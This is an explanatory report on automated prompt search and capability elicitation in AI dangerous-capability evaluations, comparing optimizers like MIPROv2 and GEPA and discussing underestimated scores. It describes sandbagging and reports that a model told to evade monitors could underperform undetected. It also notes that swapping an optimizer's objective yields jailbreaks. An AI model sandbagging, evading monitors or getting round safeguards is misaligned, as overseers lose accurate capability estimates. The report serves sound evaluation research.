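# Automated prompt search in AI safety evaluation: finding what a model can do, and the risk of misuse

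## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why does the prompt matter?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could help a person cause serious harm, or could cause such harm on its own. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. A model's score depends in part on the prompt, the text it receives as input. In automated prompt search, a program called a prompt optimizer proposes prompts, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the better ones. These programs interest evaluators because a poorly written prompt can make a capable model look harmless, but they also interest people who want a model's help in causing harm.

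*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the main areas of testing. In chemistry and biology, evaluators ask a model open-ended questions to see whether it can give instructions, solve problems in a procedure and coach a user through it. A second language model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. For cyberattack skills, AISI often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets software tools and must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. To test autonomy, evaluators check whether a model can plan and carry out long sequences of actions without a person directing each step.

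AISI uses automated tests of this kind as a quick first tier that takes a few days. If the results are surprising or worrying, it follows up with slower work, which includes tuning the test to the particular model, sessions with domain experts, and sometimes studies of whether people perform a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. If a poor prompt lowers the first score, this follow-up may never happen, and AISI lists such false negatives among its open questions.

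### How a score changes a release

A capability threshold is an ability that signals potentially severe risk and should trigger some action by the developer. That action usually concerns safeguards, which are measures, such as filters or training the model to refuse, that stop users from getting harmful help. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording of its thresholds may change.

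A developer may apply lighter safeguards when an evaluation finds little risk. In October 2025 Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, under its "AI Safety Level 2" standard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 carried the more restrictive Level 3. Anthropic chose Level 2 because testing had shown only limited risk in the production of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*. If those tests had missed a dangerous ability, Anthropic would have chosen its safeguards based on an underestimate of the risk.

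Evaluation scores rarely trigger decisions automatically, and do so even less now than in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases its recommendations for the industry on arguments for safety, whereas earlier versions relied on numbered levels. The company concedes that it cannot specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Low scores still matter in these arguments. For example, Anthropic expects that an early argument that a model will not sabotage the work people entrust to it may "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning evidence that the model could not do so if it tried.

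### What an evaluator can vary

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the question, any documents, and the instructions. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or evaluator places ahead of the user's messages, for instance to give the model a role or set the format of its answers. Worked examples are sample questions with good answers that an evaluator puts in the prompt so the model can follow their pattern. Step-by-step reasoning, or "chain of thought", is text in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer. A prompt can ask for this, but developers also train models to do it unasked, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes for the company's reasoning models.

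Two other methods change more than the prompt's wording. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run a command, read the error message and try again. Fine-tuning is additional training on a narrower set of examples. Unlike prompts and scaffolds, it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

Evaluators use the term "capability elicitation" for getting a trained model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or fine-tuning. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes it as work to unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training. The institute lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best,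 and having several copies of a model criticize one another. A better-worded question may unlock knowledge the model already has, while an internet connection enhances its abilities by supplying knowledge from outside. This difference often matters little for judging risk, because a malicious user can also connect a model to the internet, but it matters more for determining what the model itself can do.

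AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. An evaluator who skips elicitation risks underelicitation, which means scoring a model below what it could achieve. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial underelicitation was low, although its tests had not fully measured the gap. It also said it had begun to track such omissions systematically.

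### Four explanations of a low score

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model 100 questions about solving problems in laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 30 correctly. The developer had decided beforehand to apply its stricter safeguards if the model scored 60 or more. Under that rule, it can release the model with the lighter safeguards, but whether that is justified depends on why the model didn't answer the other 70 questions correctly.

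The model may lack the ability, in which case the score stays near 30 even after the evaluator rewrites the instructions, adds worked examples and allows several attempts. Lighter safeguards are then reasonable, provided that the developer tests again when circumstances change. AISI suggests retesting after major updates to a system and after outside events such as the release of a new agent framework, because such events can let users get more out of an unchanged model.

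The low score may instead be the result of a bad prompt. Suppose the evaluator demanded one-word answers to questions that take several steps to work out, and the score rises to 65 once the model has room to reason. The developer should now apply the stricter safeguards. The model is the same in both runs, and an ordinary user who asked the questions more naturally might have got the better answers without special effort.

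A third possibility is that the model refused to answer. Suppose that 60 of the 70 missing answers were refusals. The model then attempted 40 questions and got 30 of them right, or 75%. That figure is not a reliable estimate of its ability either, since the questions it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. The evaluator needs to repeat the test on a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. This is why AISI asks developers for access to such versions. If the helpful-only version scores 75%, the model has the dangerous knowledge. The decision then depends on what would happen if someone stole the weights and on how well the safeguards would hold against a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent.

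A model's refusals can change quickly for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks from AI, tested several variants of one OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The updated variant would have scored zero for capability on that task, however much the model could have done. To separate capability from refusal, SecureBio also worked with an unreleased variant that had no biological safeguards.

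Finally, the model may have failed on purpose. A model is sandbagging when it conceals its true ability during an evaluation, which presumably requires some evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested. If the developer has good reason to suspect sandbagging, the 30% should not support a release at all. The model's other scores would also be suspect, including those in areas where nobody had noticed a problem. Rewording the questions might not help, because the model could hide the ability under the new prompts too. The developer would have to hold the release and look for other kinds of evidence, for example by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks or examining its written reasoning.

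Reading that reasoning may not be enough. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, the company found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. Because Astra was told to evade monitoring, this isn't evidence that it sandbags on its own.

A single percentage can reflect all four causes without showing how much each contributed. An evaluator who reads the transcripts will usually notice refusals and often notice answers that failed because of a badly chosen format. Ignorance and deliberate failure are much harder to tell apart, since either can produce a plausible wrong answer.

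### Upper bounds and observations

A safety decision should consider the most that a determined user could get out of the model. This upper bound, called the capability ceiling here, is the best performance a model can reach on a task under stated limits on prompts, tools, budget and training. The limits matter because attackers differ in skill and resources. AISI recommends that tests for inexperienced users use prompts such people would write, while tests for a well-funded group need much more elaborate elicitation.

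A test, however, supplies only the performance that somebody observed. Write s(p) for the score a model would achieve, averaged over many questions, with prompt p and everything else fixed. An evaluator who tries prompts p₁ to pₙ learns at most the largest of s(p₁), …, s(pₙ). The ceiling is the largest value of s(p) over every prompt within the stated limits. Since the prompts on trial are only some of the permitted ones,

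max { s(p₁), …, s(pₙ) } ≤ max { s(p) : p within the limits }.

Trying another prompt can raise the left side or leave it unchanged, but we still don't know how large the remaining gap is. A single success under fair conditions proves that a model can do a task, but a model that has failed with a hundred prompts may still succeed with the next one.

The inequality holds for true average scores, but a measured score can be too high. If a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, chance alone gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Scores are also inflated when evaluators tune prompts on the questions used for the final result, so AISI uses separate questions for each. The test material may also have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks built from known software flaws. The company then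 built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently, because it was concerned about such contamination.

OpenAI's response to that model, Astra, shows how the gap between observation and upper bound can affect a decision. The company's criteria for its Critical cybersecurity threshold include the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. On August 7, 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had not yet concluded that it had, but tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. By September 1, Astra had found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI judged that the model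 met the threshold.

Ruling an ability out is the harder task, and it gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out confidently increasingly required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" as a margin for error, but the company admitted in 2024 that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques and had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Elicitation gains equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation could alone use up a margin of that size, if they carry over to dangerous tasks. AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could claim results close to the best a well-motivated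 actor might achieve. Automated search can try far more prompts than a person can, which should at least bring the observed maximum closer to the true one.

The same program works equally well for an attacker. A prompt optimizer needs a model to query, some examples, and an objective, which is a number to maximize. If that number is accuracy on a biology exam, the search may produce a better estimate of the model's ability. Replacing it with a rating of how harmful the answers are turns the program into a tool for finding jailbreaks, with no change to the code that proposes and compares prompts. Evaluators have legitimate uses for both objectives. AISI includes breaking safeguards in its elicitation methods because safeguards can hide the ability it wants to measure. OpenAI uses automated attackers, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks against its own models and to train later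 models to resist them. A successful jailbreak shows the developer what to repair, but until the repair is complete, it would work just as well for anyone else who had it.

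## How does automated prompt search work?

The hard part of automated prompt search is choosing which prompts to test, since any text could be a prompt and each test costs money.

### The optimization problem

Let x₁ to xₙ be a set of questions and y₁ to yₙ the information needed to grade them, such as correct answers or a rubric. Write M(p, x) for the model's answer to question x under prompt p, and μ for the objective, which here gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The optimizer looks for the prompt

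p* = arg max over p of (1/n) · [ μ(M(p, x₁), y₁) + … + μ(M(p, xₙ), yₙ) ].

"Arg max" means the prompt with the highest average. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the prompt's text changes. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) add a limit on the number of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one question, plus the grading. They also define the goal as a high score on new questions of the same kind. Researchers therefore score the final prompt on a held-out set of questions that they did not use in the search.

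The search methods in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) need only an objective, a program that calls a model, and some training questions, with correct answers if the objective uses them. The methods are "black-box", meaning they need neither the model's weights nor its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Anyone who can pay for a model's answers can therefore run such a search.

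Two early optimizers of this kind were APE and OPRO. APE has a model infer instructions from sample questions and answers, then keeps the ones that score best. OPRO gives a model earlier prompts with their scores and has it try to write a better one.

### Random search over worked examples

A "few-shot" prompt contains a few worked examples. Writing them by hand is slow, especially if they have to show the reasoning as well as the answer, so in few-shot bootstrapping the model produces its own. According to Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, the optimizer draws a training question at random, runs the model on it, and saves the question and the model's output only if the answer scores above a chosen threshold. It repeats this until it has, say, ten sets of four examples. It then tests each set in the prompt and returns the one with the highest average score. With 100 questions for scoring, comparing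 ten sets takes 1,000 rollouts.

The procedure treats a high-scoring answer as evidence of sound reasoning, so a lucky guess can become an example. It also needs some successes to start from, because a model that fails or refuses every training question yields no examples. This is a serious limitation on dangerous tasks, where an evaluator wants to know whether a score near zero means the model lacks the ability.

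Examples do not make up for a bad instruction either. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimizers from a deliberately weak prompt that scored 31.1%. Adding bootstrapped examples lowered the score to 29.7%, apparently because the examples reinforced the misleading instruction.

### MIPROv2: combining instructions and examples

MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in the same paper, searches over instructions as well as examples. It first bootstraps several sets of examples. A language model then writes several candidate instructions based on a summary of the training data, a description of the program and some successful examples. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best pairing of an instruction with a set of examples.

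Even this restricted problem has too many combinations to test them all. Agrawal and colleagues set the later version, MIPROv2, to prepare 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each prompt, which makes 324 pairings. A program with two prompts has 324², or about 105,000, combinations. Testing just the 324 pairings on 300 questions each would take 97,200 rollouts, but the MIPROv2 runs in that study used between 2,270 and 6,926.

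MIPROv2 needs fewer rollouts because it uses Bayesian search, which keeps a statistical estimate of how good each choice is and updates it after every trial. If instruction 7 has scored well with three sets of examples, the search will try it with a fourth before returning to an instruction that has scored badly twice. In the original algorithm, each trial uses a small random batch of questions. Because scores from small batches are noisy, the optimizer periodically tests the leading combination of instruction and examples on the full training set. At the end, it returns the best of the combinations it has tested in full.

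In the 2024 experiments, which used the small open model Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat simpler optimizers on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Good examples often produced the largest gains, but instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. MIPRO's main weakness is that it fixes the candidates before the Bayesian search begins, so if all 18 instructions omit something important, the search can't add it.

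### GEPA: rewriting the prompt after reading failures

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps writing new instructions as it goes. It divides the training questions into a feedback set and a validation set, scores the starting prompt on every validation question, and then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool of candidates and runs the model with it on a few feedback questions (three, in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues).
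2. A language model reads the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler, and writes a revised prompt.
3. GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same questions and discards it if the average score has not improved.
4. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the revised prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. For programs with several prompts, it revises one at a time, and an optional "merge" step combines the prompts of two successful candidates.

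Suppose a model answers questions about a train timetable. Prompt A reads "Answer the question about the timetable." On six validation questions (a real set would have dozens or hundreds), the model gets numbers 1, 2 and 4 right, or 50%. GEPA then runs prompt A on three feedback questions, and the model gets one right. In one failure, it wrote "1 hour 10 minutes" where the answer key has "70". In the other, a train left at 23:40 and arrived at 00:25, and the model didn't account for the journey running past midnight.

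The rewriting model reads the transcripts and produces prompt B: "Give the answer as a number of minutes. If the arrival time is earlier than the departure time, the train arrives the next day." With B, the model gets all three feedback questions right, so B goes on to the validation set. There the model gets five of the six questions right, or 83%. It now fails question 4, which asks what time a train arrives, because B's instruction is to answer with a number of minutes.

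GEPA keeps A because it is the only prompt that solves question 4, whereas an optimizer that always continued from the best prompt would abandon it. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of validation questions on which each prompt has the best score so far, including ties. A has three such questions and B has five, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/8 and B with probability 5/8. Suppose a later revision, C, also covers questions about the time of day and solves all six. C then does at least as well as A and B on every question and better on some, so GEPA stops selecting A and B. The prompts that no other prompt beats in this way are called the Pareto front.

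This first round took 18 rollouts, 12 of them for validation, which shows which prompts are better. At full scale, validation takes an even larger share. With 300 validation questions, each accepted prompt uses 306 rollouts, so GEPA's budget of 6,871 rollouts on one task allowed at most 21 accepted revisions.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by itself on four tasks. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 percentage points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

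GEPA gives the rewriting model a standing instruction to include any niche facts about the task that it finds in the transcripts and feedback. A GEPA prompt can therefore supply knowledge the model being tested lacked, as well as draw out knowledge it had. To tell which happened, an evaluator has to read the winning prompt.

### The 2025 comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. They ran the GRPO comparison on six tasks with only one model, Qwen3 8B, which is small and has public weights. The table gives Qwen3 8B's scores on held-out questions, in percent. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

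| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private data from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
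| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by about 6 percentage points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, but lost by 6 on AIME. The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts", comes from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The whole search used 3,593 rollouts, so the reduction was closer to sevenfold. On IFBench, GRPO also ended with a lower score than the starting prompt, and GEPA gained less than two points.

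The comparison may understate what reinforcement learning can do. Agrawal and colleagues note that other recent projects gave GRPO up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. In their main runs, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, although a check with full training on one task found a similar gap. GEPA also received more information than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its feedback listed the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a number. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that richer feedback may improve a search whether it changes prompts or weights. The results tables give a single score per method and task, with no error bars, so it is unknown how much the scores would change if the search were run again.

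GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 is better supported, because the two optimizers had nearly equal budgets and GEPA scored higher on both models tested. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%, and all six searches together cost $86. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B averaged 62.0% when used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini.

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the objective and had GEPA search for an instruction that lowered scores without contradicting the task. The prompt it found surrounded the formatting rule with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. This prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

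### Where the search fails

Later studies have confirmed that GEPA can help, but its results vary a lot by task. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GEPA raised the score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1% but left the score on AIME 2025 almost unchanged, at 46.9% compared with 47.0%.

Gao and colleagues trace the difference to noise. Suppose an optimizer compares N prompts on one question and samples M answers with each, and let qₙ be the true chance of a correct answer with prompt n. The measured scores will have an expected variance of

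(N − 1)/N² · Σ qₙ(1 − qₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (qₙ − q̄)²,

where q̄ is the average of the qₙ. The first term comes from chance in the model's answers and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the prompts, which are what the optimizer needs to detect. If two prompts have true success rates of 50% and 54%, the second term is 0.0004 and the first is about 0.125/M. It takes more than 300 answers per prompt before the real difference contributes as much as chance does.

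The real differences between prompts were large on IFBench but small on AIME, where adding questions made the problem worse because a prompt that helped with one question hurt on another and the effects canceled out. Gao and colleagues responded by using a different optimizer, which trains a model to write prompts, and training on only the two AIME 2024 questions whose results varied most from prompt to prompt. The resulting prompt encouraged the model to write out its unedited thinking, including doubts and dead ends, and raised the AIME 2025 score to 54.0%. GEPA's flat result on the same test therefore didn't show that the model had reached its limit, since there was a prompt seven points better that GEPA hadn't found.

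The starting prompt can also determine the result. In *ESPO*, GEPA started with a weak prompt for classifying the sentiment of tweets and raised the score from 37.6% to 68.6%. But when *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) gave GEPA a defective prompt for grade-school mathematics, accuracy fell from 23.8% to 13.5%. A different optimizer, which tests several explanations of a failure in parallel and sometimes restarts at random, reached 87.6% from the same defective prompt. An evaluator who ran only GEPA would have concluded that the model was bad at grade-school mathematics.

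Researchers also disagree about whether GEPA's pool of candidates is necessary. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) keep a single prompt and have a strong "teacher" model revise it repeatedly based on the results. Their method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. This is hard to reconcile with the six points that Agrawal and colleagues gained from their selection rule. Perhaps a weak rewriter needs a varied pool more than a strong one does, because it makes more bad revisions that it has to recover from.

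### Do the rewrites work like gradients?

Some optimizers, such as TextGrad, treat written feedback as a "textual gradient". In ordinary training, a gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, and the training program takes many small steps in that direction. These optimizers instead have a language model describe how an answer should change to score better, then how the prompt should change to produce such an answer. The model then uses this feedback to rewrite the prompt.

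In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far the analogy between feedback and gradients holds. They optimized prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. If the feedback acted like a gradient, training against a false answer key should ruin the prompt, and training on the same 30 questions many times should improve scores on those questions but not on new ones (overfitting).

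False answer keys caused no significant drop in score on any of the three tasks, even though Melcer and colleagues ran 30 separate searches for each of the simpler configurations. They saw no overfitting after 100 steps, and prompts trained on a false key did not lead the model to give the false answers. Asking for a new prompt in one step worked about as well as the chain of three questions, except on the logic puzzles in one setting. On two of the tasks, asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any training questions also raised the score.

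Melcer and colleagues think the optimizer mostly discovers general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers within the length limit, and that it can do so even with a false answer key. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GEPA. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 85.2% to 90.8% with a prompt that demanded only the final answer and specified its format. Gains like these correct an underestimate of the model's ability, but they don't show that the model has become better at mathematics.

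Sometimes the advice in a prompt is wrong and still raises the score. One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles told the model that every puzzle has a definite solution, although the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". This advice came from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's answers) that had marked a puzzle incorrectly. It helped because the model being tested answered "unknown" far too often.

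For one configuration on these puzzles, Melcer and colleagues also examined why it helps to test new prompts before adopting them. Testing one candidate at each step and rejecting it if it did worse did not significantly improve results, but choosing the best of five did. This suggests that the gain came from having more chances to find a good prompt. The result may not carry over to other tasks. Elsewhere, choosing among three candidates mostly made no significant difference, though those comparisons used only five searches each and could have missed moderate effects.

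An experiment closer to GEPA found that both the number of attempts and the content of the feedback matter. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) ran a GEPA-like search on five datasets with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and varied what the rewriting model was shown. The average score rose by 8.0 points when the rewriting model was shown only failures. When it was shown no examples, the score rose by 4.5 points if the optimizer tested the rewrites on a few questions, and by 1.4 points if it didn't. Rewriting without examples and filtering the results therefore achieved more than half of the best average gain. The rest of that gain depended heavily on one mathematics dataset, and each figure comes from a single search per dataset.

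### Searching over scaffolds

Several optimizers from 2026 rewrite the scaffold, the software around the model. The formula stays the same, with a program in place of the prompt. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to rewrite the scaffold. The agent has access to a folder with the code, scores and full transcripts of every earlier attempt. It chooses what to read and writes a new scaffold, which the system tests and adds to the folder. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds.

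The agent needed the transcripts to do well. On a text classification task, the best scaffold scored 56.7% on the questions used in the search when the agent could read transcripts, but 41.3% when it could see only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores didn't help. GEPA, which gives its rewriting model far less to read, reached 40.2%.

Lee and colleagues also ran their search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the scaffold it found. On the public leaderboard, the same model scores between 58.0% and 81.8% with scaffolds that people built, so a tester who used the worst of these would have underestimated the model by more than 20 points. The 76.4% is probably somewhat inflated, though, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. *StarHarness* (2026) avoids this by testing on tasks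 kept out of the search.

Code is harder to rewrite than text, since one mistake can stop the whole program. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a version of GEPA that could edit code produced no valid candidates in its first phase. The prompt-only version ran, but its prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and filled up with notes on individual training tasks. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) edits the scaffold only after text improvements level off, and requires a person to approve the first structural changes.

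*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) alternates between rewriting the scaffold and training the model. After each round of training, the search moves to tasks that the model never solved during that round. Because the weights change between rounds, a high final score doesn't measure what the evaluator's original model can do.

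## How much does prompt search raise a model's score?

Researchers at Stanford University compared prompts for six models. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average score by about five points, and searching for better wording after that added almost nothing. Other experiments found larger gains from search. How much search helps depends on the task, the model and the quality of the starting prompt.

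### The Stanford comparison

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) combined two existing tools, HELM and DSPy. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard that typically gives every model the same fixed prompt. DSPy is a software library that builds prompts from interchangeable parts and includes several optimizers.

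The researchers used seven benchmarks. Three cover general reasoning, graduate-level science and grade-school mathematics, and four cover medicine. Each model answered the questions with five kinds of prompt:

- HELM's usual prompt, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning
- the same instruction in DSPy's template
- the DSPy template with a request to reason step by step
- a prompt with worked examples chosen by random search
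- a prompt with instructions and worked examples chosen by MIPROv2

The prompts from both optimizers also included instructions to reason step by step. The optimizers used only training questions, and HELM scored every final answer the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy template | Step-by-step reasoning | Random search | MIPROv2 |
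|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

The new template raised the average from 60.5% to 61.4%, and the request for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. The two optimizers together averaged 66.3%. The request for reasoning added 26 tokens (words or parts of words) to the template, while the optimizers' prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's.

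Aali and colleagues tested whether reasoning caused the gains by keeping the instructions and examples fixed and turning only the reasoning on or off. On a benchmark of medical calculations, reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's average score from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. The choice of prompt made little difference on a test of spotting errors in clinical notes, perhaps because the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

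o3 Mini gained least, at 2.3 points. OpenAI had trained it to reason unasked, and its average was slightly lower with the request for reasoning than without it. The same request would probably do little for today's leading models, which developers also train to reason.

Aali and colleagues report an overall improvement of 6%, meaning percentage points. That figure uses each model's highest-scoring method on the test questions, which an evaluator could not have known beforehand. Choosing the method in hindsight makes little difference here, since random search alone gives 6.0 points and simply asking for reasoning gives 5.7.

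Hindsight had more effect on the finding that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, because the researchers chose the best method separately for each model on each benchmark after seeing the scores. On MMLU-Pro, the general reasoning test, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt but trailed 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. Both differences are within the margin of error, which is about three points for each score. The change on grade-school mathematics is more convincing, because GPT-4o went from three points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to more than six points ahead.

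The searches were also small. Random search tried 16 combinations and MIPROv2 tried 13, on at most 100 validation questions, and no search cost more than $10. MMLU-Pro had only 35 validation questions, and Llama scored 56.5% on it with the prompt MIPROv2 chose, compared with 64.7% with HELM's prompt and 68.5% with the plain request for reasoning. The models' answers were also limited to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

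On some tasks, prompt search raised scores more than asking for step-by-step reasoning did. Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 78.8% with MIPROv2. On MMLU-Pro, GEPA beat the request for reasoning by 5.6 points for GPT-4o but did worse for four of the six models. GEPA's larger gains in the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues came partly from tasks such as searching through several documents, where a prompt has more to explain than on a multiple-choice question because it can spell out a procedure that the model would not otherwise follow.

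### How far published tests lag behind

The six models in the Stanford comparison came out between May 2024 and August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) show how common such delays are. They used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing.

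The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on this index, and the gap grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The gap is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text state when the tests were run. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. The 746 papers that could be scored from a stated date had a median gap of 3.52 points, though researchers who report dates may also be more careful about which model they test.

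Many papers also leave out how the researchers ran the model. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on. Reasoning accounts for most of the gain in the Stanford comparison, so a low score is hard to interpret without this detail. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so it is unknown how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a newer model or a better setup.

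### Changing the scaffold

A change of scaffold can move a score much further than the average prompt effect at Stanford. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model worked with three scaffolds:

- a simple loop, known as ReAct, in which the model alternates between planning and acting
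- a team in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater checks the work, with the same model in every role
- a plan-first scaffold, in which the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out

Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, and turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes. The table shows the gap in score between each model's best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points.

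| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

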